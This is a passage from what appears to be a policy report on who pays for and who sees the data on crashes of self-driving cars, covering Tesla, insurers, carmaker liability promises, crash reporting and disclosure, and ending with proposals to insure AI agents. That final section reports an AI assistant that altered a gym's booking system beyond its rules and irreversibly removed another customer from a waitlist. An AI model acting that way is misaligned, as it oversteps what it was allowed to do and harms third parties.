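| Tesla's insurers set a discount for FSD | Tesla and any reinsurers, less what Tesla earns from extra FSD subscriptions | Tesla, and state regulators who review its prices |
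| Lemonade sets a discount using Tesla's data | Lemonade and its reinsurers | Lemonade, from its own claims |
| Waymo and Swiss Re publish a joint study | Nobody directly, but any insurer that bases its prices on the study | The two companies; outsiders can only compare it with crash reports |

Tesla knows most about the software, but because it also sells FSD subscriptions, outsiders can't read much into its discount.

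Swiss Re and Waymo explained their study's method and reported the number of miles it covered, which neither Tesla nor Lemonade has done for its discount. But publishing a wrong result would mainly damage Swiss Re's and Waymo's reputations. Waymo pays for its crashes, or for insurance against them, regardless of the study's result. Swiss Re would lose money only if it then reinsured driverless cars too cheaply.

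Lemonade's claims will eventually test Tesla's data. If Tesla's figures understate the risk, Lemonade will pay for crashes that it did not expect. Lemonade's price will therefore be the most informative of the three in the long run, provided that Tesla correctly labels which miles FSD drove. For example, if a driver grabs the wheel a second before a crash, someone has to decide whether FSD was driving, and Tesla holds most of the evidence.

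### Growth as a reason to underprice

An insurer that is trying hard to grow, as Lemonade is, may also charge too little. Lemonade's car insurance premiums rose by 63% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to Phillips, it has told investors that the share of people who buy after asking for a quote is about 70% higher when the policy includes the FSD discount. On its second-quarter call, Lemonade (2026) said that demand for car insurance responds strongly to price. Its chief executive, Daniel Schreiber, said that it could accept thinner margins than its competitors to gain market share.

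Schreiber's justification was that Lemonade spends less on handling claims, about 7% of premiums for cars. Such savings, if real, would justify lower prices for every mile, but they don't explain why an FSD mile should cost half as much as one that a person drives. Lemonade must either expect fewer claims or be paying to attract Tesla owners, who tend to be wealthy and might buy home and pet insurance too.

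The smaller discount for older Teslas slightly favours the first explanation, because a company that only wanted attention would have little reason to distinguish between software versions. Alternatively, Lemonade may expect some reduction, perhaps 30%, and treat the rest of the discount as marketing.

Tesla can subsidise insurance for as long as it helps to sell cars and software, but Lemonade has promised investors a full year of profit in 2027, before interest, tax and some other costs, and a policy that keeps losing money would make that harder. If Lemonade still offers half-price miles in 2028, when most of the injury claims from 2026 will have arrived, that would be much stronger evidence than the launch offer.

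## What contracts, company promises and statutes say about who pays

Lemonade has to pay for crashes on the miles it insures at half price because its policies cover them. A carmaker that promises to accept liability has often signed no contract to do so. The value of such a promise depends on which crashes it covers and whether anyone can enforce it.

### Volvo and Mercedes-Benz

In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised in a speech in Washington that Volvo would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo's press release, *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving*, states the promise in a single sentence and doesn't define autonomous mode or explain how to claim.

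Taken literally, the promise covers every crash in that mode, even one without a defect. Volvo may have meant only crashes caused by its own mistakes. IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents* quotes Volvo engineer Erik Coelingh on mistakes the company made "in designing the brakes or writing the software". Product liability law already makes carmakers pay for most such mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes* reported that Google and Mercedes made similar promises within days of Volvo's, but only for crashes in which their technology was at fault.

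A victim would have struggled to enforce Volvo's promise. Samuelsson was talking about future cars, and a pedestrian hit by one would have had no contract with Volvo. A buyer might have had a stronger claim, since American law can treat a seller's specific claims about a product as a warranty. CarAdvice's *‘Very significant’: The Mercedes-Benz decision that could fast track autonomous cars* says that the promise had major exemptions and applied mainly to official trials. Volvo does not appear to have sold a car that drives itself without supervision, so its customers have had nothing to claim for.

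Mercedes did sell such a car. Its Drive Pilot system drives in slow traffic on certain motorways and lets the driver look away until it signals the driver to take over. California's motor vehicle department made Mercedes the first company allowed to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public in the state (California DMV, 2023). In 2022 the magazine Road & Track reported that Mercedes would accept full legal responsibility whenever Drive Pilot was active. The lawyers Nelson and Niehaus (2022) called this commitment "practically illusory" in its effect on American consumers and insurers.

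Other accounts of the promise are narrower than the magazine's. According to Thatcham Research's *Mercedes-Benz to accept liability for accidents when Automated Driving System engaged*, Mercedes accepted responsibility for collisions directly caused by a fault in its technology, but not for those in which the driver failed in their duty of care. Mercedes-Benz's *Legal framework* says that the car's registered holder is liable, as is a careless driver, that the manufacturer may be liable for a defect, and that the same rules apply to conventional cars. On this reading, Mercedes promised little more than to obey existing law. In Germany the holder is liable even if they were not careless, so the holder's insurer would normally pay first and then have to make a case against Mercedes.

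The exception for careless drivers could lead to disputes. Suppose Drive Pilot asks a driver who is watching a film to take over, and the car hits a van eight seconds later. Mercedes could argue that the driver reacted too slowly, and the driver could argue that the car should have braked in the meantime. Much of the evidence would be in the car's records.

American customers also can't count on having Drive Pilot for as long as they own the car. Mercedes-Benz USA's *Special Terms and Conditions for Mercedes-Benz DRIVE PILOT Subscription Services* (2024) let the company change or end the service for any reason and limit the subscriber's remedy to a partial refund. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class launched in early 2026. There is no public record of Mercedes paying for a crash under its promise.

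### BYD's parking promise

In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for losses when its cars park themselves. The promise covers only cars in China with its God's Eye driver-assistance system, and it does not cover driving on the road. An owner whose car scrapes a pillar while parking itself can contact BYD's service department without involving an insurer, so next year's premium doesn't rise.

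BYD's promise is more useful than Volvo's because it applies to cars people already own and tells them whom to contact. It is also easier to enforce, since under China's Civil Code an advertisement can count as a contractual offer if it is specific enough. BYD has not published how many claims it has paid.

Parking is also a cheap risk for BYD to take on. If one automated manoeuvre in 10,000 caused 3,000 yuan of damage, a car that parks itself 300 times a year would cost BYD 90 yuan a year, or about $13. BYD would still have a reason to fix a parking fault, because it would pay for almost all the damage. But outside insurers would never see these claims, so they couldn't tell whether the system was improving.

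Some other Chinese companies cover driving on the road, but only up to a limit. Xpeng has sold a service for 239 yuan a year that pays up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), and brands that use Huawei's driving system have offered up to 5 million yuan. These products mostly cover systems that a human must supervise, so the driver remains legally responsible and the company promises to cover some of the driver's costs.

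Shenzhen went further in 2022 with rules for driverless cars. If a fully autonomous car is at fault in a crash with nobody driving, its owner or manager compensates the victim, and may then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. An owner without good insurance could have to pay first and prove the defect later. A promise like BYD's would spare the owner that, but BYD's covers only parking.

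### Tesla's Cybercab

The Cybercab is a two-seat Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals. In November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers to buy one for $29,990, with the first deliveries due in Austin in December. Owners must also pay $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription". TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers, but it won't move* (2026) notes that if an owner cancels the subscription, the car can't be used on public roads, because a person has no way to drive it.

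The subscription covers the driving software, maintenance and roadside assistance, but not insurance. The sales agreements described in *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) require owners to find their own insurance but give Tesla unusual control over the car. Owners who sell their Cybercab without Tesla's permission face a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Owners generally can't lend the car unless they ride along. Tesla also decides where the car can travel, and according to Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, it can suspend autonomous driving if an owner breaks the agreement.

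Under George Priest's theory of warranties, Tesla would pay for most Cybercab crashes, because it controls the software and replaces the tyres. A Cybercab owner can't make the car brake sooner, but can avoid some accidents, for example by checking for cyclists before opening a door.

Tesla's insurance requirement doesn't settle who is liable. A liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes, and a Cybercab's owner may owe nothing. Suppose a Cybercab runs a red light in Austin with its owner as a passenger and causes $400,000 in injuries to a cyclist. Under Texas law, a car's owner is generally liable for someone else's driving only if the owner was careless in lending the car or the driver was working for the owner. If a court applied the same rule to software, the owner's insurer could refuse to pay, and the cyclist would have to prove a case against Tesla. Even if the owner were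 liable, the minimum coverage Texas requires would pay at most $30,000 for one person's injuries.

The answer could differ in Florida, where the Cybercab can operate in three cities, according to Potter. Florida's courts have long held car owners responsible for careless driving by people they lend their cars to. It is unclear whether the courts would extend this rule to software that the owner can't control.

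The insurer's chances of recovering its money from Tesla are also uncertain. When an insurer pursues Tesla over damage to a customer's car, any limits in the customer's contract with Tesla generally apply to the insurer too. Tesla's American subscription agreement for FSD limits what Tesla will repay in a dispute to one monthly payment. If a similar limit applied to the Cybercab and a court enforced it, an insurer that paid $20,000 for a wrecked car might recover $299. The limit would not apply to the cyclist's own claim, because the cyclist has no contract with Tesla.

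Tesla offers better terms where the law requires them. Its Irish contract, the *FSD Capability Supervised Subscription Agreement*, has a clause that restricts how the system may work but explicitly preserves the company's mandatory liability for defects.

The Cybercab's legal status adds to the uncertainty. Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating how Tesla certified a car without the manual controls that federal rules typically require.

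### Roamly's policy

On 18 November 2026, days after Tesla opened orders, the insurance business Roamly announced a policy for private Cybercab owners. *Roamly Targets Tesla* (Scott, 2026) reports that Roamly created a separate category for it instead of adapting an ordinary motor policy. Roamly monitors the car through Tesla's data link, as Lemonade does, and plans to offer the policy wherever Tesla sells the car.

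An ordinary motor insurer relies heavily on the driver's age and record, which are almost useless for assessing a Cybercab. Roamly must instead estimate how often cars driven by Tesla's software crash on the routes its customers use. If its estimate is wrong, somebody outside Tesla will lose money, but Roamly's announcement does not identify the company that carries the risk. It also omits the policy limits and what happens if the owner isn't legally liable. Without those details, the announcement shows only that a business is willing to sell the policy.

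### What Tesla's passengers agree to

The same question of liability arises for passengers in Tesla's own ride service. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, which apply to rides with a safety driver, limit Tesla's liability for any claim to the fare or $100, whichever is greater. Under these terms, a passenger who paid $20 and suffered $50,000 of injuries could collect at most $100 from Tesla. The June 2025 terms of Tesla's driverless Robotaxi service, as quoted by Slashdot, contain a similar limit.

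A court might well refuse to apply the limit to a serious injury. In California, for example, a company that carries the public cannot use a contract to avoid liability for gross negligence. But the clause could still discourage an injured passenger who reads it and doesn't consult a lawyer.

The terms also send most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge or jury. Passengers must first write to Tesla and wait 60 days, then pay a filing fee, which Tesla refunds if they win. Tesla pays the other arbitration fees, but passengers normally pay for their own lawyers and experts. Passengers can use a small claims court instead, but they can't join a class action. These terms make it hard to pursue a fault that does a little harm to many people, because few will hire a software expert for a $2,000 injury claim.

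The arbitration clause covers any aspect of the passenger's relationship with Tesla, including earlier claims about its products. A Tesla owner who takes one ride might give up the right to sue over a fault in their own car. Passengers can opt out within 30 days, but only by mailing a letter to a P.O. box in Fremont, California. The terms are written to bind everyone in the car, including people who didn't book the ride. Pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to the terms, so they can still sue Tesla in court.

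### Britain pays the victim first

When Volvo made its promise, it wasn't clear under British law who would pay. A lawyer quoted in Out-Law News' *Volvo to 'accept full liability' for collisions involving its autonomous vehicles* thought it could be the driver, the maker of the technology or the maker of a component. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driving seat. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

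Under the Act, the insurer need not compensate the person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because that person carelessly let it drive itself when it shouldn't have. The Act also doesn't cover damage to the self-driving car. A policy can exclude injuries to an owner who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

Once the insurer has settled with the victim, it can claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim for the accident, and it generally has two years to start that claim. The Act doesn't make the carmaker automatically liable, so to recover money from it the insurer has to prove negligence or a defect. The victim is paid promptly whether or not the insurer's claim succeeds.

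When the insurer belongs to the carmaker, nobody sues the carmaker to recover what the insurer paid victims, because the insurer would be suing its own parent. The group still bears the full cost of the crashes, but since victims don't have to prove a defect to be paid, there may be no claim in which anyone examines whether the software was defective.

The exception for missed updates creates a further conflict. The Act treats an update as critical if the car would be unsafe without it, but an owner will often know this only if the carmaker explains it. A carmaker that owned the insurer would both write the warning and save money when an injured owner had ignored it, so it might be tempted to mark every update as critical. Automatic updates would reduce this problem.

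The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this compensation scheme and also requires a company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, to answer for how the car drives. This company will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and able to keep the car driving safely and legally. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

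The 2024 Act can partly make up for an affiliated insurer's failure to sue, because the regulator can act against a dangerous car even when nobody has an unpaid claim. The government expects the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how readily the regulator uses these powers.

### California's $5 million rule

California requires companies that test or deploy autonomous vehicles on its roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. They can do this with an insurance policy, a surety bond (another company's promise to pay if they don't) or a certificate of self-insurance. A company with enough money can therefore meet the rule without an outside insurer assessing its software.

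This requirement is reasonable for ordinary crashes, and it keeps out companies that couldn't pay for even a few bad ones. But the $5 million does not increase with the size of the fleet. If a faulty update caused 200 crashes in a day, each with $50,000 of harm, the total would be $10 million. A single case can cost far more, as the August 2025 Autopilot verdict of about $243 million against Tesla shows. A company owes whatever a court awards, but the rule ensures only that it can pay the first $5 million.

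The rule also doesn't apply to cars that a human supervises. Reuters' *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025) quotes a notice in which Tesla told customers that its California rides used FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver. A service like this comes under the state's rules for hired cars with drivers, which have their own insurance requirements.

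### Whether a refusal to insure is a warning

Tesla's decision to leave insurance to Cybercab owners may not reflect a lack of confidence in the car. Under signalling theory, buyers should suspect a maker that offers less cover than it could, but Tesla already bears the risk of this car in its own fleet, which has 278 Cybercabs according to a crowdsourced count cited by TechSpot. If Tesla thought the car was too dangerous to insure, it would have even more reason to keep it out of that fleet.

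Tesla may want to keep the advertised price down. Elon Musk has already called the $299 fee too high, and adding, say, $150 of insurance would bring it to $449. The owner has to pay for insurance either way, but Tesla's price looks lower if another company bills for it.

Insurers may also refuse to cover driverless cars because they fear lawsuits, even if they consider the software safe. *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports an underwriter's warning that fewer injuries may not reduce what insurers lose in American courts. For example, if a driverless car injured half as many people as a human driver would, but juries awarded each victim three times as much because the defendant was a rich technology company, its injury claims would cost 50% more.

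Buyers would learn more from a refusal by Tesla's own insurers. One of them already sells policies in Texas, where the first Cybercabs are due, and nothing in the published terms rules out a Cybercab policy from Tesla. If that insurer declined to cover the car, or charged much more than Roamly, buyers would have reason to worry, because Tesla knows more than any outsider about how often the software fails. So would Roamly, because it might be winning customers only by underestimating the risk.

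## Who gets to see the risk data

Tesla's advantage over Roamly comes from its records of how its software drives and crashes. Outsiders see parts of those records, depending on who they are and where they ask. In the earlier example, a car's software mistook a closed lane for an open one and the car hit a stationary van, doing $100,000 of harm. Suppose the car was a Tesla using FSD (Supervised) and an ambulance took the van's driver to hospital.

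### From the car to the maker and the insurer

The fullest record of a crash is in the car's own computer, which can store camera images, what the software detected and what the driver did. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to its crash data, explains that some manufacturers receive a large amount of data almost immediately after a crash, while others may not hear of it unless the owner contacts them. Tesla is in the first group, and its staff also see failures that may never lead to a claim. A June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) cites former employees who labelled video from Tesla's cars and saw one car hit a concrete wall and others nearly hit children.

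The owner gets much less data. Since 2015, US law has given owners the data in their car's event data recorder, a standard device that stores a few seconds of speed, braking and seat-belt use. It would show that the Tesla didn't slow down for the van, but not that the software had classified the lane as open. An outside insurer can read the recorder with the owner's permission, but it generally needs Tesla's cooperation or a court order for anything more. Tesla's own insurer could ask its parent company for the rest, though no rule requires it to before closing the claim.

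### What insurers file

The insurer next records the crash in its accounts. Its annual statement lists premiums and claims by state and type of cover, so claims for the van and its driver count toward the liability total, and the claim for the Tesla counts toward the vehicle damage total. The insurer must also file its prices with state regulators and, in many states, the calculations behind them. These rate filings can break claims down by place, type of driver or model of car. Much of this information is public, although some states let insurers keep scoring models confidential.

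Neither document normally separates miles driven by software from miles driven by people. Suppose an insurer's customers drive 1 billion miles in a year, 300 million of them with the software on, and make 3,000 claims. That total is consistent with one claim per million miles for the software and 3.9 for human drivers, but also with six for the software and 1.7 for human drivers. The loss ratio would be the same in both cases if the claims cost the same. The forms date from a time when a person drove every car, and many outside insurers couldn't report the split today because they don't know whether a person or the software was driving.

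Claims data split by driving mode are most likely to appear in an insurer's filing for a discount like Tesla's, because the insurer has to justify the lower price. But the insurer may use other evidence, as Tesla had to when it launched in California.

A pure captive discloses far less. It sends financial reports to the regulator that licensed it, but these are usually confidential, and it has no public prices to file. Vermont, which licenses more captives than any other US state, keeps even its examination reports on them secret. If Tesla's robotaxi fleet had hit the van and a captive had paid, the public wouldn't see the payment unless it was large enough to matter in Tesla's own accounts. A fleet operator that pays claims itself, without an insurance company, doesn't file an insurer's annual statement. Outsiders know Tesla Insurance's loss ratios only because it sells to the public, so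 they could know less about what crashes cost as Tesla moves from selling cars to running them.

### What the safety agency receives

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and expires in April 2028 unless the agency renews it. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a maker can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed back control just before impact.

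The maker of a supervised system has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Makers of driverless cars have the same deadline for these crashes and for any crash after which a vehicle needed towing. They report lesser crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Penalties for failing to report can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

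Tesla would have to report the crash with the van because the van's driver went to hospital. If nobody had been hurt and no airbag had deployed, Tesla would not have had to report it, even if both vehicles were wrecked. Until 2025, a supervised crash was also reportable if a vehicle had to be towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised NHTSA for dropping that requirement instead of fixing the under-reporting of such crashes.

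A maker's duty to report a crash begins when it has "notice" of it, and the order counts claims, demands and lawsuits as notice whether or not the maker has verified them. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators it names. A carmaker's insurance subsidiary is a separate company, so it's unclear whether a claim made to the subsidiary counts as notice before somebody passes it on to the carmaker. The carmaker might then have a legal reason to keep its claims staff and its engineers apart, which would prevent the feedback from claims to engineering that is supposed to justify the arrangement. This gap matters less for Tesla, which gets crash data from its cars anyway, than for makers that don't.

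NHTSA can also ask for more information than the form contains. In December 2025 it asked Tesla for data on 22 reported crashes, and in March 2026 it asked for data on another eight. Tesla sent the data with letters asking the agency to keep it confidential.

### What reaches the public

NHTSA publishes the reports in a monthly spreadsheet, with the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number removed. The maker can ask the agency to withhold three other things: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions the maker had designed the system for, and the crash narrative. In the example, anyone could learn that a Tesla had hit a van in a certain city and month and that someone went to hospital, but Tesla could ask NHTSA to withhold that the software had misread a closed lane.

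The narrative can change what a record seems to mean. The coded fields for a September 2026 Tesla robotaxi crash in Dallas list a collision with a "fixed object" that led to a hospital visit. According to the narrative, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later alleged having sought medical care.

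For most of a year, Tesla was the only driverless operator to withhold every crash narrative. In May 2026 it released all 17, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* found that the software was not to blame for most of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two happened while a remote operator was driving. An insurer would want to know that, because better software wouldn't have prevented either crash. The coded fields alone had not made the remote operators' role clear to outsiders.

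Tesla still withholds crash narratives for cars that a human supervises. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) described two deaths in crashes with Teslas that had driver assistance engaged and were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November on three more fatal crashes identified from the redacted federal records.

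The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing fields. Tesla told the court that competitors could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. The judge largely agreed. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the version data and narratives qualify as confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown how revealing whether a car was operating in the intended conditions would cause harm. Tesla published its robotaxi narratives within weeks of the ruling, so it evidently didn't think every narrative was too valuable to release.

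NHTSA had a poor record in earlier cases of this kind. Salon (2019) counted nine concluded lawsuits over its records since 2007, and the agency had to hand over documents in all nine. Wolfe, in *Highway safety agency with dubious record in public information lawsuits*, describes one brought by a researcher who doubted NHTSA's statement that crash rates fell by about 40% after Tesla added its Autosteer feature. The data lacked usable mileage for most of the cars, and the crash rate had risen among those with complete mileage. That group was too small and unusual to show that Autosteer caused crashes, but the 40% figure, which had stood for two years, had no sound basis either.

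### What a lawsuit can extract

The parties disputed the crash record in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which led to a verdict of about $243 million against Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

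Lawyers suing Tesla over a crash wanted the data showing what the car had detected, but Tesla said it didn't have it. They turned to a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. "For any reasonable person, it was obvious the data was there," he told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review. He recovered the data from the car's computer, along with signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the crash. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

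On 1 August 2025 the jury put two thirds of the blame on McGee and one third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

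Tesla has considerable support in the appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association also signed a U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief supporting Tesla. Many motor insurers also sell liability cover to businesses, so they would have to pay more if large verdicts became common, even if they gain when courts hold carmakers liable.

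The case shows that a lawsuit can uncover data a maker has failed to produce, but this one involved a death, took six years and needed a specialist who knew where to look. Few lawyers would go to that expense over a $100,000 crash with a van.

### Europe's closed file

European regulators must approve a system like FSD before customers can use it, so they see safety evidence before the first insurance claim. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 and has since urged the rest of the EU to accept it. But it won't say how it concluded that the system was safe. In August, Kirkham and Mannes reported for Reuters that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the review secret, citing e-mails they obtained through a public-records request.

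IT之家's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, adds that in April 2025 Tesla sought confirmation that RDW would "never" release any FSD documents. RDW says it decided on its own to protect Tesla's commercial secrets. Regulators in six other countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to publish FSD test data, even the data RDW has shared with them. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds, thinks the tests and the analysis should be public. Frank Mutze of the European Transport Safety Council said that without this information people can only trust that RDW did the necessary work.

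That trust is harder to give because Tesla's own figures are disputed. In June, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reported that Tesla had shown Swedish and Dutch officials statistics comparing FSD crashes serious enough to set off an airbag with a national crash rate that included minor collisions. That comparison makes almost any car look safe. According to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had done extensive tests of its own on tracks and public roads instead of relying on Tesla's statistics. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. Meanwhile, Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) describes a pressure campaign by Tesla for approval across Europe.

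### The case for secrecy

In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), the letter about the eight crashes, Tesla argued that release would show rivals what its software can do, which data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. Some of this deserves protection. A competitor could learn a lot from detailed logs of how the software handled hundreds of difficult situations, and a company that had to publish every internal investigation might investigate less or write less down.

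But rivals can't learn any of this from the number of claims per million miles. They can use it to judge how well the software works, which is what Tesla told the court it feared, but buyers and insurers need to judge the same thing. Tesla already publishes safety statistics it chooses itself, so it can't be objecting to every comparison.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold individual records. A location and an exact time can identify an injured person, and a car's logs show where its owner goes. Publishing totals instead avoids most of the problem, if the publisher combines very small groups.

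Raw crash counts can also mislead, NHTSA warns. A maker whose cars report crashes automatically will seem to have more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. The federal reports leave out mileage and fleet size. If one company reports 200 crashes over 100 million miles and another reports 50 over 10 million, the second has two and a half times the crash rate but looks four times safer by raw count. This is a good reason to publish mileage too. Companies can evidently supply such figures when they have to. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), Tesla had never disclosed the size of its robotaxi fleet until new regulations made it public in May 2026, and the fleet had 59 vehicles in June.

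### Remedies, and what European and British law already requires

Rival insurers could receive the same data as the maker's own insurer. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closest to this. The owner of a connected car can tell the maker to send the car's data to another company, such as an insurer. The maker can insist on safeguards for trade secrets but can refuse outright only in exceptional cases. If the Tesla had hit the van in Lyon, the owner's insurer could have asked for much of the raw data, but it couldn't have demanded Tesla's own analysis of the crash or figures for other people's cars. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government make data sharing a condition of authorising a self-driving car, but the scheme isn't running yet and won't cover supervised systems. In the United States, Lemonade's access depends on a data link that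 Tesla controls.

Makers could also report crashes and claims by automation mode. International rules for driver-assistance systems, which EU countries apply, already require makers to monitor their systems in use and report safety-critical events to the approval authority. EU rules for fully automated vehicles impose a similar duty. Officials need not publish these reports, which don't cover ordinary insurance claims. The British Act will require the government to publish regular assessments of how self-driving cars perform. Neither European nor British law appears to require insurers to report claims by whether a person or the automated system was driving.

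An independent claims database would let researchers do for other makers what Swiss Re did for Waymo, without relying on one insurer's files. The Highway Loss Data Institute already pools American claims, and British insurers share claims records to catch fraud, but neither system routinely records whether software was driving. Adding that information would be technically simple. Insurers would send the database each car's identification number and the time of the crash, the maker would add the driving mode and software version, and the database would publish only totals. Makers' own insurers would have to take part, because their claims matter most here.

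Insurers could also be required to report suspected defects to the safety agency. State Farm's Firestone warning was voluntary, and the law that followed put reporting duties on manufacturers alone. European law requires manufacturers to report serious risks to the authorities, and the British Act makes it a crime for an authorised self-driving company to withhold certain safety information from the regulator. Neither imposes a general reporting duty on motor insurers. Such a duty would need a threshold, because a safety agency would learn little from thousands of single complaints. Three unexplained claims of the same kind on the same software version might be a reasonable starting point.

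The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, will also make crash data easier to obtain in court. Once an injured person has a plausible case, a judge can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the judge must presume that the product was defective, so a maker that couldn't find its crash data would be worse off than one that produced them. An outside insurer that has paid the victim can use the same rule to recover its money.

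### A minimum data table

A regulator could ask for the following figures every quarter, for each model.

| Data | What the company reports | What it would show | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles by mode | Miles driven by unsupervised software, supervised software and people, on motorways and on other roads | Crash rates on similar roads | Public |
| Claims by mode | Claims opened, paid and closed without payment, by who was driving at impact and in the 30 seconds before | Whether software hands over control just before it crashes | Public |
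| Severity | Deaths, injuries and the amount paid or still expected, updated for three years | Whether crashes are getting worse, including late injury claims | Public, with small groups combined |
| Fault finding | Driver, software or hardware, another road user, shared, or not determined | Whether the insurer looks for the cause | Totals public, files open to the regulator |
| Software version | The version in each crash, and the miles driven on each version | Whether an update made the car safer | Regulator; the public sees coded labels |
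| Recoveries sought | Number and value of repayments requested from the maker, its suppliers and other insurers | Whether an affiliated insurer ever holds its parent responsible | Public |

The crash with the van would add one claim under supervised software, one injury, $100,000 of harm and a finding that the software was at fault. If Tesla's insurer had paid, the crash would probably add nothing under recoveries from the maker. That alone would not be suspicious, since the group would already have borne the loss. A large share of claims marked "not determined" would be more worrying, particularly if outside insurers found a cause in most of their crashes with the same model.

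Outside insurers would have to complete the table too, and the maker would have to tell them which mode the car was in. The regulator could check the answers by comparing a sample of claims with the cars' logs. The duty to report should fall on whoever first pays for a crash, including a captive insurer or a fleet that insures itself. Otherwise a maker could stop reporting by keeping its cars and selling rides.

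## Proposals to require insurance for AI agents

Crash-reporting rules cover vehicles, but software outside vehicles can now cause expensive damage too. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, such as searching websites, running code or making bookings. Some scholars want to require companies that develop the most capable agents to carry liability insurance. The effect of this requirement would depend largely on whether developers could meet it by insuring themselves.

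### How agents differ from cars

All the harm an AI agent does can fall on people who have never heard of it, whereas a car crash often hurts people who bought the car or chose to ride in it. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant whose user wanted to book gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. The user got what they wanted and had little reason to complain, so the assistant's maker was unlikely to lose a sale.

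Responsibility is also harder to assign for an agent than for a driverless car. One company usually writes the car's software and decides where the car can go. With an agent, a developer trains the underlying model, another company (the deployer) builds it into a product, and a user tells it what to do. Any of them might have prevented the gym incident. The developer could have trained the model to ask before changing someone else's booking, the deployer could have limited what the agent could change, and the user could have checked the agent's plan. An insurer that covers only one of them may have to pay first and then argue about how much the others owe.

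Insurers worry most about one fault striking many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering them all expects about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs every business $100,000. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs, so it needs far more capital to be able to pay its claims.

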